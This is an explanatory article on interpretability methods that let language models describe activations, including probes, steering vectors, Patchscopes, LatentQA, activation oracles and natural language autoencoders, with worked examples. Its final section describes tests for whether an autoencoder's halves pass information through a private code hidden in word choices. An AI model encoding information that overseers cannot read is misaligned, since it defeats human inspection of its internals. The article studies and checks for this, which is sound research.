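# Can language models describe their own activations in words?

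## What does it mean for a language model to read its own activations?

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers in this computation activations. They contain much of the information the model has computed about the text, such as its topic or whether a film review is favourable, but a person can't see this by looking at the numbers. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to get language models to read activations, which means stating in ordinary words what the model's own activations, or those of a copy, represent. Sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative in tone, is a convenient running example because researchers have known since 2017 how to find it inside a model.

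### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later work follows. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, also copy information between positions, so the vector at the full stop of a review can hold information about the whole sentence. After the last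 layer, the model turns the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, so a ten-token review produces 480 activations, or 768,000 numbers.

In a model's activations, a direction, which is a particular mixture of many entries, can carry meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean something. The dot product, w · h, measures how far an activation h extends along a direction w. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

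### Finding sentiment with a linear probe

Researchers found early on that a single number represented sentiment in an older kind of network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model with 4,096 internal units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. One unit tracked sentiment so closely that a cut-off on its value classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the model wrote, the reviews mostly came out positive or negative to match.

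In transformers, the design behind current language models, sentiment is spread across many entries of the activation vector. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the standard tool for finding it, the linear probe. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled reviews through the model and records one activation h from each, always at the same layer and usually at the last token. The probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold t, and it classifies a review as positive if w · h is above t. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and t, converts the score w · h − t into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and t step by step to raise the probability of the correct labels. It does not change the language model's own weights. The researcher then measures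 the probe's accuracy on reviews not used in training.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of small open models. They used template sentences of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". One of their methods was a probe. A simpler one was to subtract the average activation of the negative sentences from the average activation of the positive ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the directions these two methods found had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means they point exactly the same way.

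A probe can recover sentiment from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether a model used it, Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction while the model classified film reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and deleting the direction only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. The models apparently store a clause's overall sentiment at punctuation, so an activation from a comma may carry more information about a review's tone than one from an adjective. The sentiment at a given word can also change between layers. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" is on the negative side in GPT-2's early layers but on the positive side by the tenth.

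### Adding sentiment by steering

Researchers can also use the same subtraction to change the model's activations. They subtract the mean activation of negative texts from the mean activation of positive texts to get a steering vector, v. At a chosen layer, they replace the activation h with h + αv, and the remaining layers run as usual. A larger positive α pushes the model more strongly towards positive sentiment, and a negative α pushes it towards negative sentiment.

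Earlier methods ran a separate optimisation to find each such vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient (typically between 3 and 15) and added the result to the model's activations while it processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Middle layers tended to work best, though finding a good layer and coefficient took some searching.

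Over many texts, the effect is much weaker than that example suggests. Turner and colleagues had OPT, an open model from Meta, continue positive IMDB reviews. Steering raised the share of negative continuations from 17.5% to 43.2% but made the text somewhat less fluent. The direction still matters, since a push of the same size in an arbitrary direction does much less. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, steered two small Qwen2.5 models and measured how much this changed each model's preference for the answer "positive" over "negative". In the larger model, on sentences from film reviews, a push of 5% of the activation's length along the sentiment direction shifted this preference by 2.33, compared with 0.47 for the most effective of 50 random directions.

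A toy example with two-number activations shows how steering can change a probe's output. If activations for positive reviews average (2, 1) and those for negative reviews average (0, 1), then v = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0). Sentiment lies along the first number, and the second holds something unrelated, perhaps formality. A sensible probe is w = (1, 0) with the threshold halfway between the means, at 1. The review "Dull plot, and I left early" has activation (0.2, 1.3). Its score is 0.2, below the threshold, so the probe classifies it as negative. Adding αv with α = 0.5 changes the activation to (1.2, 1.3). The score is now 1.2, so the probe classifies the review as positive.

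The review's text hasn't changed, so anyone who reads it will still call it negative, but anyone who reads only the activation should call it positive. This is why it matters whether a result concerns natural activations, which ordinary text produces, or steered activations, to which an experimenter has added a vector. Natural activations nearly always agree with the text, so a correct answer could have come from either, whereas steering makes the two disagree.

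(It does so only while the text stays fixed. If the steered model goes on writing, its new sentences will lean positive as well, and a reader can infer the push from those.)

### Two set-ups under one phrase

"Reading its own activations" can refer to two quite different experiments.

One kind uses a verbaliser, a language model that receives extracted activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them. The model that the activations come from is the target model. In one example from *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues run the target model on a film review, take three activations from layer 18, and insert them into the prompt of a fine-tuned copy, followed by the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The copy never receives the review. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also uses a frozen target model and a separate copy that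 learns to write the descriptions.

The activations are only loosely the verbaliser's "own", because the verbaliser starts from the target's weights and then goes through training that the target never had. Karvonen and colleagues also applied verbalisers trained on one model's activations to versions of that model with further fine-tuning. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that the verbaliser and the target can even belong to different model families.

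In the other kind of experiment, the experimenter asks the running model to report on its own state instead of extracting its activations. The answer comes from the same computation that the question is about. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observes that training data contain many examples of introspection, so a model can give a plausible account of its inner state without access to that state, and conversation alone cannot reveal whether it has access. Lindsey therefore altered the state directly, by adding the steering vector of a known concept, and compared the answers with those from runs where nothing was added. An answer counts as introspective only if it is accurate and would have been different had the state been different. The state must also influence the answer internally, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier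 sentences does not qualify.

The literature often discusses models' reports on their own activations alongside trained verbalisers' descriptions of activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), for instance, mentions Lindsey's result in the same paragraph as trained verbalisers. But success in one is weak evidence about the other. If a verbaliser correctly names the sentiment of an activation, this shows that the activation contained that information, but does not show whether the target model could have reported it. Similarly, when a model fails to report that its activations have been shifted towards gloom, a probe on the same activations may easily detect the shift.

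### Why sentiment is a useful test and a treacherous one

Sentiment is a good test case because labelled data are plentiful, there is a known direction to compare a description with, and steering along that direction is easy. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank alone has 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human ratings. However, the known direction may not capture everything a model represents about sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores whether the way a text uses sentiment changes its representation beyond a single shared axis. If it does, a description could be right about something that the standard probe misses.

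The bigger difficulty is that sentiment is usually obvious from the words. Khan and colleagues trained probes on the full activations of their two Qwen models and classified 91.7% and 93.5% of a set of tweets correctly. When they asked the models about the same tweets, they got 85.9% and 89.8%. Most of the gap for the larger model came from calibration. Refitting the cut-off between its "positive" and "negative" answers on labelled tweets raised its accuracy to 92.5%, though the same refit did not help the smaller model. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, both models got between 92% and 95% right when asked. A score of 93% on reviews like these is therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser reads sentiment from the activations, because it could instead be recovering the words and judging those.

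### Three comparisons and a score

Three baselines help to sort this out.

- The **linear probe** shows how much sentiment a very simple classifier can get from the same activations. If the probe reaches 92% and the verbaliser 75%, the information was there and the verbaliser missed some of it. If the probe is near chance too, the layer or token may be a bad place to look.
- The **text-only baseline** is a model that answers the same question from the text, without activations. Li and colleagues use it to test for privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internals and not from its input or by prompting it. If a task really needs such information, taking the activations away should hurt.
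- The **no-activation baseline** is the verbaliser itself, given its question and no activation. Suppose 70% of the test reviews are positive and fine-tuning has left the verbaliser inclined to answer yes. It can then score 70% while reading nothing.

Beating the no-activation baseline shows that the activations contributed something, but that may only be information about the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a verbaliser can reconstruct the surrounding words from an activation and answer from the reconstruction, a shortcut known as text inversion. The text-only baseline is therefore harder to beat than the no-activation baseline on natural activations. Steering can make it easy to beat. For example, if a coin toss decides whether +αv or −αv is added to the activations for each review, a model given only the original review can do no better than 50% at guessing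 which was added.

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many studies instead report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three positive reviews score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative reviews score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine positive–negative pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two, so seven pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. For a verbaliser, which answers in words, the score can be the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no".

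In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting whether a text contained a concept, and methods that used activations did only slightly better than methods that used the text alone. Across 500 concepts of many kinds, the difference between mean activations reached an average AUC of 0.942, and linear probes reached 0.940. A language model that judged only the text reached 0.929. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, partly because a language model had written the test texts and left statistical traces in them.

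To measure whether a reader detects steering, the AUC has to compare steered activations, as the positive cases, with unsteered ones, as the negative cases. The AUC for telling good reviews from bad doesn't measure this. In the toy example, adding αv raises every review's score by 2α. If all the reviews are steered with α = 1, the probe classifies nearly all of them as positive, but their order stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

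## How is an activation given to a language model to describe?

A language model takes text as input, but its layers work on vectors, and an activation is a vector. A researcher can therefore put a dummy word into a prompt, let the model start processing it, and replace the word's vector with an activation recorded earlier. The remaining layers then process the activation as part of the prompt. Nearly all verbalisers use some version of this method. They differ mainly in where the activation is inserted and how much training the model reading it gets beforehand.

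### Untrained readers: Patchscopes and SelfIE

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) gave a model activations to describe without training it. They first run the model on a source text and record the activation at one layer and token. Then they run the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, "x", replace the vector at "x" with the recorded activation at a chosen layer, and let the model continue generating text. The output depends heavily on the second prompt. "The largest city in x" produces a fact about a country. A list of names, each with a short description, followed by "x", produces a description of whatever the activation represents. For sentiment, one could put the last activation of a film review into "The tone of x is".

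One example follows the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. Vicuna wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales, from the activations of the first two layers. It described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife from layer 5, and named Diana, with her dates and her marriage, from layer 6. So the vector at the last token comes to include information from the earlier words over the first six layers. A probe would have detected this only if someone had chosen the right categories in advance.

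The dates weren't in the source text, though, and they may not have been in the activation either. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, once an activation identifies Diana, the remaining layers can supply the rest from what the model learned about her in training. Their method therefore shows what the later layers can produce from an activation, which may be more than the activation contains.

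They also compared the method with linear probes on twelve kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, using GPT-J, an older open model. The untrained method was significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. It named a company's chief executive correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. These results are less damaging to probes than they sound, because half of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples to train and test a probe on, and the scoring counted the untrained method as correct if the answer appeared after insertion at any one of the model's layers.

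*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) independently arrived at nearly the same method. Its prompt contains a placeholder message, and the model's reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The placeholder is repeated five times, and all five vectors at the third layer are replaced with the same activation. Chen, Vondrick and Mao tested this on descriptions of scenes from text-based games by asking which of two states an object was in. They recovered 60% to 80% of the states, depending on the layer. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

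Chen and colleagues noticed that the model tends to keep writing beyond what the activation represents. If an activation represents Mount Everest, the model may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, when only "Mount Everest" comes from the activation. To identify which words come from the activation, they compute a relevancy score for each word, which is the word's probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it. "Everest" gets a high score, while "attraction" gets a low one because it follows from the words already written. This method applies the no-activation baseline word by word, and it takes little compute to check any fluent description this way.

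Models that haven't been trained to read activations do so unreliably, because an activation from the middle of a network is unlike anything the early layers normally receive. The size of the inserted vector also affects the description. When Li, Guo and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), they had to try each vector at five sizes, from its original length to 50 times that, and keep the best description.

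### LatentQA: training a reader with hidden instructions

The obvious remedy is to train the reader on activations, but that requires examples of activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has a list of what activations mean. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026; preprint 2024) avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the activations should contain. They give the target model an instruction followed by an ordinary request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The target answers "It be blue, matey". A second language model then writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The reader, which they call a decoder, starts as a copy of the target. It receives the target's activations and the question, and is trained to produce the answer.

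If the decoder receives the activations of the word "pirate" itself, it may learn just to recognise the word. For part of the training, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only the activations of the request, not those of the instruction. The request's activations still contain some information about the instruction, because attention copies information forward from earlier tokens.

Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of the target model and insert them at the start of the decoder's computation, so that all of the decoder's layers can process them. The dataset has 16,732 examples, covering goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

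The trained decoder did far better than the untrained methods. In one test, the target model was under a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular person, and the decoder received only the activations of the user's messages. Across 25 scientists, the decoder beat SelfIE by 77.3 percentage points. It beat GPT-4, which read the whole conversation but not the hidden instruction, by 18.7 points. The target model had seen that instruction, so its activations could have carried the name. On six of the fact tasks from *Patchscopes*, the decoder averaged 70%, compared with 32% for the untrained method and 38% for linear probes. The comparison with probes is loose, since Pan and colleagues took those numbers from the earlier experiments on GPT-J and ran their own decoder on Llama-3-8B. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues later found that a model given only the text does about as well as the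 decoder on the same tasks.

Other researchers have confirmed the gap between trained and untrained readers. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the same open-ended questions to several readers of Qwen3-4B's activations and compared the answers with reference answers using BERTScore, which measures closeness in meaning. LatentQA, a trained reader, scored 0.327. The untrained readers Patchscopes and SelfIE scored −0.190 and −0.199, lower than a useless answer would score.

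It was less clear how far a decoder would generalize beyond hidden instructions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as one of LatentQA's open problems.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a model that could answer arbitrary questions about activations, including questions unlike any in its training. They called it an activation oracle. They started with a copy of the target model and trained it with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of extra weights.

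The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer the activations come from, then a question mark as a placeholder token for each activation, then a question. For the film review in the previous section, the full prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

The oracle processes this prompt as usual through its first two layers. At that point each placeholder has a vector h of its own. The researchers rescale the recorded activation v to the same length as h and add it:

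h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2). Then ‖h‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5 and ‖v‖ = 2. Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5). Adding that to h = (3, 4) gives h' = (3, 9). The oracle's remaining layers then run on (3, 9) as usual.

If v had been (0, 200), the result would have been the same. Vectors from different layers can have very different lengths, and so can differences between two activations, which researchers sometimes also want to read. The rescaling, called norm-matching, gives them all the same length without any tuning. It also discards the activation's original length, so the oracle can't recover information encoded only in that length. The effect of steering should normally remain after rescaling, because adding a steering vector usually changes an activation's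 direction too. In the previous section, steering changed the toy review's activation from (0.2, 1.3) to (1.2, 1.3), which points in a clearly different direction.

LatentQA had replaced the placeholder's vector with the activation, and Karvonen and colleagues tried that first. During training, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew before they reached the point of insertion, becoming 20 times longer when insertion came after the first layer and 100,000 times longer when it came after the second. Whatever an ordinary layer adds to a vector that long would have little effect. Switching to norm-matched addition fixed the problem. Replacement can still work, though. For the oracle built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers replaced the vector with an activation scaled to a constant size.

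There is less evidence for choosing the second layer. On Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the first layer instead lowered scores by 1% to 11% on three tests. The researchers found no difference in training loss on the two smaller models they checked. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that the scores may have dropped because the residual stream after the first layer points in quite different directions than it does at later depths, and has settled after the second.

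### What the oracle learns from

The training set has about 1 million examples, or 65 million tokens, from three tasks.

The largest task has 600,000 examples and needs no labels. The oracle gets one activation, or several neighbouring ones, from a web page or a chat, and has to write the tokens that came just before or after. These never overlap with the tokens whose activations it receives, so it can't succeed by naming those tokens. The task is easy to scale up because it can use any text.

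Another 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions, drawn equally from seven existing datasets. One of these is SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with only positive and negative labels. The others cover questions such as whether a statement is true or what tense a sentence is in. The activations come from one to five tokens before the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues vary the position because an oracle that was always given activations from the same position became brittle. Two thirds of these examples supply only one activation, because activations from a whole sentence would make text inversion easy.

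The oracle was trained on labelled film reviews, with almost the same question that researchers later ask it. On sentiment, it is much like a probe trained on 48,000 examples, so a correct answer there is not evidence that it can answer questions it wasn't trained on.

The last 64,000 examples are LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions. Half keep the original format, and the other half supply activations from only one to three tokens.

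In each task, the activations come in equal shares from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target's layers. Most of the tests use the halfway point, which is layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Because the LoRA weights are separate, the researchers can switch them off to produce activations from the plain model and switch them on again to train the oracle, so they need only one copy of the network. Training took only 10 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

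The mix of training data matters as well as the amount. Karvonen and colleagues trained one oracle on 400,000 questions of the second and third kinds, and another on 400,000 examples of which 60% were the text-prediction task. The second oracle did better on most tests, although it had far fewer questions to learn from. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

The recipe also seems to work on other models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reran it unchanged on Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting oracle scored between 84.1% and 92.5% on three yes-or-no tasks it was not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

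It's possible that the training mostly teaches the model to use a skill it already has. In a forum post, *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, the author replaced the LoRA weights for Qwen3-8B with trained vectors, two for each of the 36 layers. That is 36 × 2 × 4,096, or about 295,000 numbers, compared with about 175 million in the LoRA version. The tiny oracle came close to the standard one at finding a secret word but fell well short on facts about invented people. The author also ran both with no activations supplied. The tiny version dropped to chance, while the standard oracle still got 60% of the yes-or-no questions about the invented people right. Some of what looks like reading can evidently come from habits of answering. (The author suspects a bug in how the shared test code generates the "no" cases, so the 60% may not be exact.)

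A failure is just as hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation may represent a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

### A better recipe

The first oracles often gave answers that contained made-up details or were too vague to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, published in June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, attributed part of this problem to the LatentQA questions. Many of the questions were about details of a complicated prompt. An activation may not represent those details, so such questions reward guessing.

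The researchers generated new questions from the target's own reasoning. Current models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers gave such passages to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told it to split each one in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. The oracle then received only those activations. It could do well if they already indicated where the reasoning was going, but much less well by reconstructing the text of the first part.

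AObench is a set of eleven tests built to measure progress. In one, the oracle predicts whether the target model is about to abandon its line of reasoning. Another supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, as they should if it uses more than the tokens. None of the tests is about sentiment. The overall score is adjusted for chance, so guessing earns about 0.

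The original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one 0.435. The researchers also tested most of the changes separately:

| Change to the original recipe | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions in place of LatentQA's | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Text-prediction task on the target's own writing, not web pages | 0.244 to 0.274 |
| Layer 22 in place of layer 18 | up by 0.025 |
| Five neighbouring layers (21 to 25) together | up by about 0.05 |
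| Injection at double strength, as the last step | a small further gain |

Doubling the strength means adding 2‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, which in the example above would give (3, 14) instead of (3, 9). Bauer and colleagues think this helps because language models usually spread their attention fairly evenly over a prompt, and a single token rarely matters as much as the placeholder does here. Doubling had only a slight effect on the overall score, but it raised a separate score for not inventing things from 79% to 85%.

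The number of tokens the activations come from also matters. When the researchers asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50, possibly because one activation doesn't contain the whole answer.

I would be cautious about the near-doubling of the headline score, because language models graded the open-ended answers and the researchers found those graders noisy. The second row of the table also overlaps with the first, since the new questions too come from the target's own writing. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and the usability gains substantial.

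### Does the reader have to be a copy of the target?

All of these trained readers started as copies of their targets. A smaller model could read a large model's activations with less compute, and one reader could serve many targets. But two models trained separately won't necessarily use the same directions for the same things. Positive sentiment might lie along one direction in the first model and an unrelated one in the second, and their vectors may not even have the same number of entries.

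A simple linear map can be enough to let one model describe the activations of another in the same family. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted such a map between the layers of Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B and used it to insert the smaller model's activations into the larger one. The larger model generally described them better than the smaller model did. In the Pythia family, using a larger model did not help much.

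The first serious attempt to have a model from one family read activations from another failed. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a LatentQA decoder built on Mistral's Ministral to read activations from Meta's Llama 3. It answered 8% of the questions correctly on average over six kinds of fact, compared with 64% when Llama read its own activations. On countries' currencies, the score fell from 79% with Llama as the reader to zero with Ministral. Patchscopes did poorly in this test with either reader.

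Zhao and colleagues had much more success with an adapter, a small network that translates between the models. It turns one activation into a series of vectors like those the reader normally gets for words, and these go in front of the question. The researchers first train only the adapter, so that it produces vectors from which the reader can rebuild the original text. They then train the adapter together with a set of LoRA weights on the reader, using about 950,000 questions and answers. For a new target model, they can keep the reader as it is and train only a new adapter.

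When Llama-3.1-8B read its own activations in this way, it got a BERTScore of 0.379. Qwen3-4B, from a different family and half the size, got 0.369 reading the same model, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reader got 0.388, slightly better than Llama itself. So the failure with Ministral does not hold for every pair of models. The adapter and its warm-up probably explain part of the difference, and the much larger training set may explain as much.

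Two of Zhao and colleagues' findings matter for sentiment. Their verbaliser was better at concrete facts about people and places than at abstract tasks, including sentiment. When given no activation, the fine-tuned reader did badly on facts but much better than an untrained model on classification-style questions, because training had taught it what such answers look like. Since the first training stage consists of rebuilding text, the information that passes so easily between the models may be mostly the text.

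Other things being equal, a copy of the model that produced an activation still describes it better than a different model does. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this most directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations up into many directions that ideally have one meaning each, and trained several models to describe such directions from inside Llama-3.1-8B. The first score in the table below is for new directions of the same kind, and a language model grades how similar each description is to a reference description. The second score is for whole activations, which the models had not trained on. Another model predicts from the description alone how strongly the activation should match each token of a text, and the score is 100 times the correlation between these predictions and the true values.

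| Model that writes the description | Single directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| SelfIE, untrained (best of five sizes) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

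The differences are modest on the familiar kind of input, but on whole activations the other models do worse than the target does with no training. The target also learned faster, reaching 89% of its final score on whole activations with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 46% of its own, lower final score.

Li, Guo and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning that a model can explain its own internals better than other models can. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that the pattern follows from the architecture, because a copy of the target already works in the target's representational space, while any other model must first learn a translation. We therefore can't infer from this advantage whether a model introspects in the psychological sense.

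The table fits that reply well. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target but describes the target's activations just as well, presumably because the two models have similar activations. Fitting a map in advance nearly tripled the 70B model's score, even though the 70B model was still a different model from the target. Li, Guo and colleagues also attribute the results to similarity between activations, so the disagreement is largely about terminology.

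One of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A", and trained models to predict how its answer would change without the hint. The predictors saw only the text, so they had no activations to translate. The copy of Qwen still predicted better than Llama did, by 83.4% to 58.1%. The likelier explanation here is that the copy can work out what it would answer and report the result without inspecting its activations, much as a person can predict their own reply to a question by answering it silently. Singh and colleagues explain a similar experiment by other researchers this way.

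## How can a model learn to describe activations without labelled answers?

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training to things people have thought to ask about. Nobody can list everything contained in an activation taken while a model is partway through an ordinary web page, so a verbaliser has no correct description to imitate.

One way is to test whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. The activation then serves as the correct answer, so any text can supply training data. Chalnev tried this in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) and found that the descriptions were often plausible but lost a lot of information, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues arrived at the idea independently and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models in May 2026. They call their system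 a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then restores the input from it. In an NLA, the code is a few paragraphs of English.

### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of a placeholder token, and writes four or five short passages. The activation goes in before the first layer, where a word's starting vector would normally be, and the researchers make it much longer than such a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the length helps here by letting the activation pass through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process it, although very long vectors caused problems for Karvonen and colleagues.

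The reconstructor receives only the description, not the activation. It has the target model's layers only up to the one the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through. After it processes the description, a learned matrix and offset convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

If h is the activation, z a description of it and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, training tries to minimise the loss

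E‖h − AR(z)‖²

‖h − AR(z)‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, and E means the average over many activations and many sampled descriptions. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that if the guess also has length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss then depends only on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

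### Training without an answer key

Training goes badly if the verbaliser and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target model, because the verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write Claude's answer from the snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from Claude's answer. Claude's answers serve as rough labels, but they are guesses made from the text without access to the activation.

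The two halves then train together by repeating these steps:

1. The target model processes a batch of texts, and the researchers record activations from it.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector. The description's reward is −‖h − AR(z)‖², so a closer guess means a higher reward.
4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its guesses closer to the original activations.
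5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser's weights to make the better-rewarded descriptions of each activation more likely and the others less likely.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is words. Training by regression involves calculating how a tiny change to each weight would change the error. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so this calculation can't pass back through the description to the verbaliser.

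The reward doesn't require readable English. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Besides adding the warm start, the researchers reduce the verbaliser's reward by a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had right after the warm start. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) multiplies the divergence by 0.01. An unusual wording therefore has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

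### Measuring the reconstruction

Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a positive review and (0.6, 0.8) from a negative one. Their average is (0.8, 0.4), which is a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2 from each. The reconstructor guesses (0.96, 0.28) for the positive review and (0.8, 0.6) for the negative one. Each guess has a squared error of 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.2 = 0.6. Each guess's cosine similarity with the original activation is 0.96, much higher than the FVE, but the average already has a cosine similarity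 of 0.89 with both activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

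### Private codes and quotations

An NLA could get a high FVE without describing anything if its two halves developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by altering descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. If the information were hidden in odd word choices or in the order of the passages, paraphrasing the description, shuffling its passages or translating it into French should ruin the reconstruction. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that the reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were masked.

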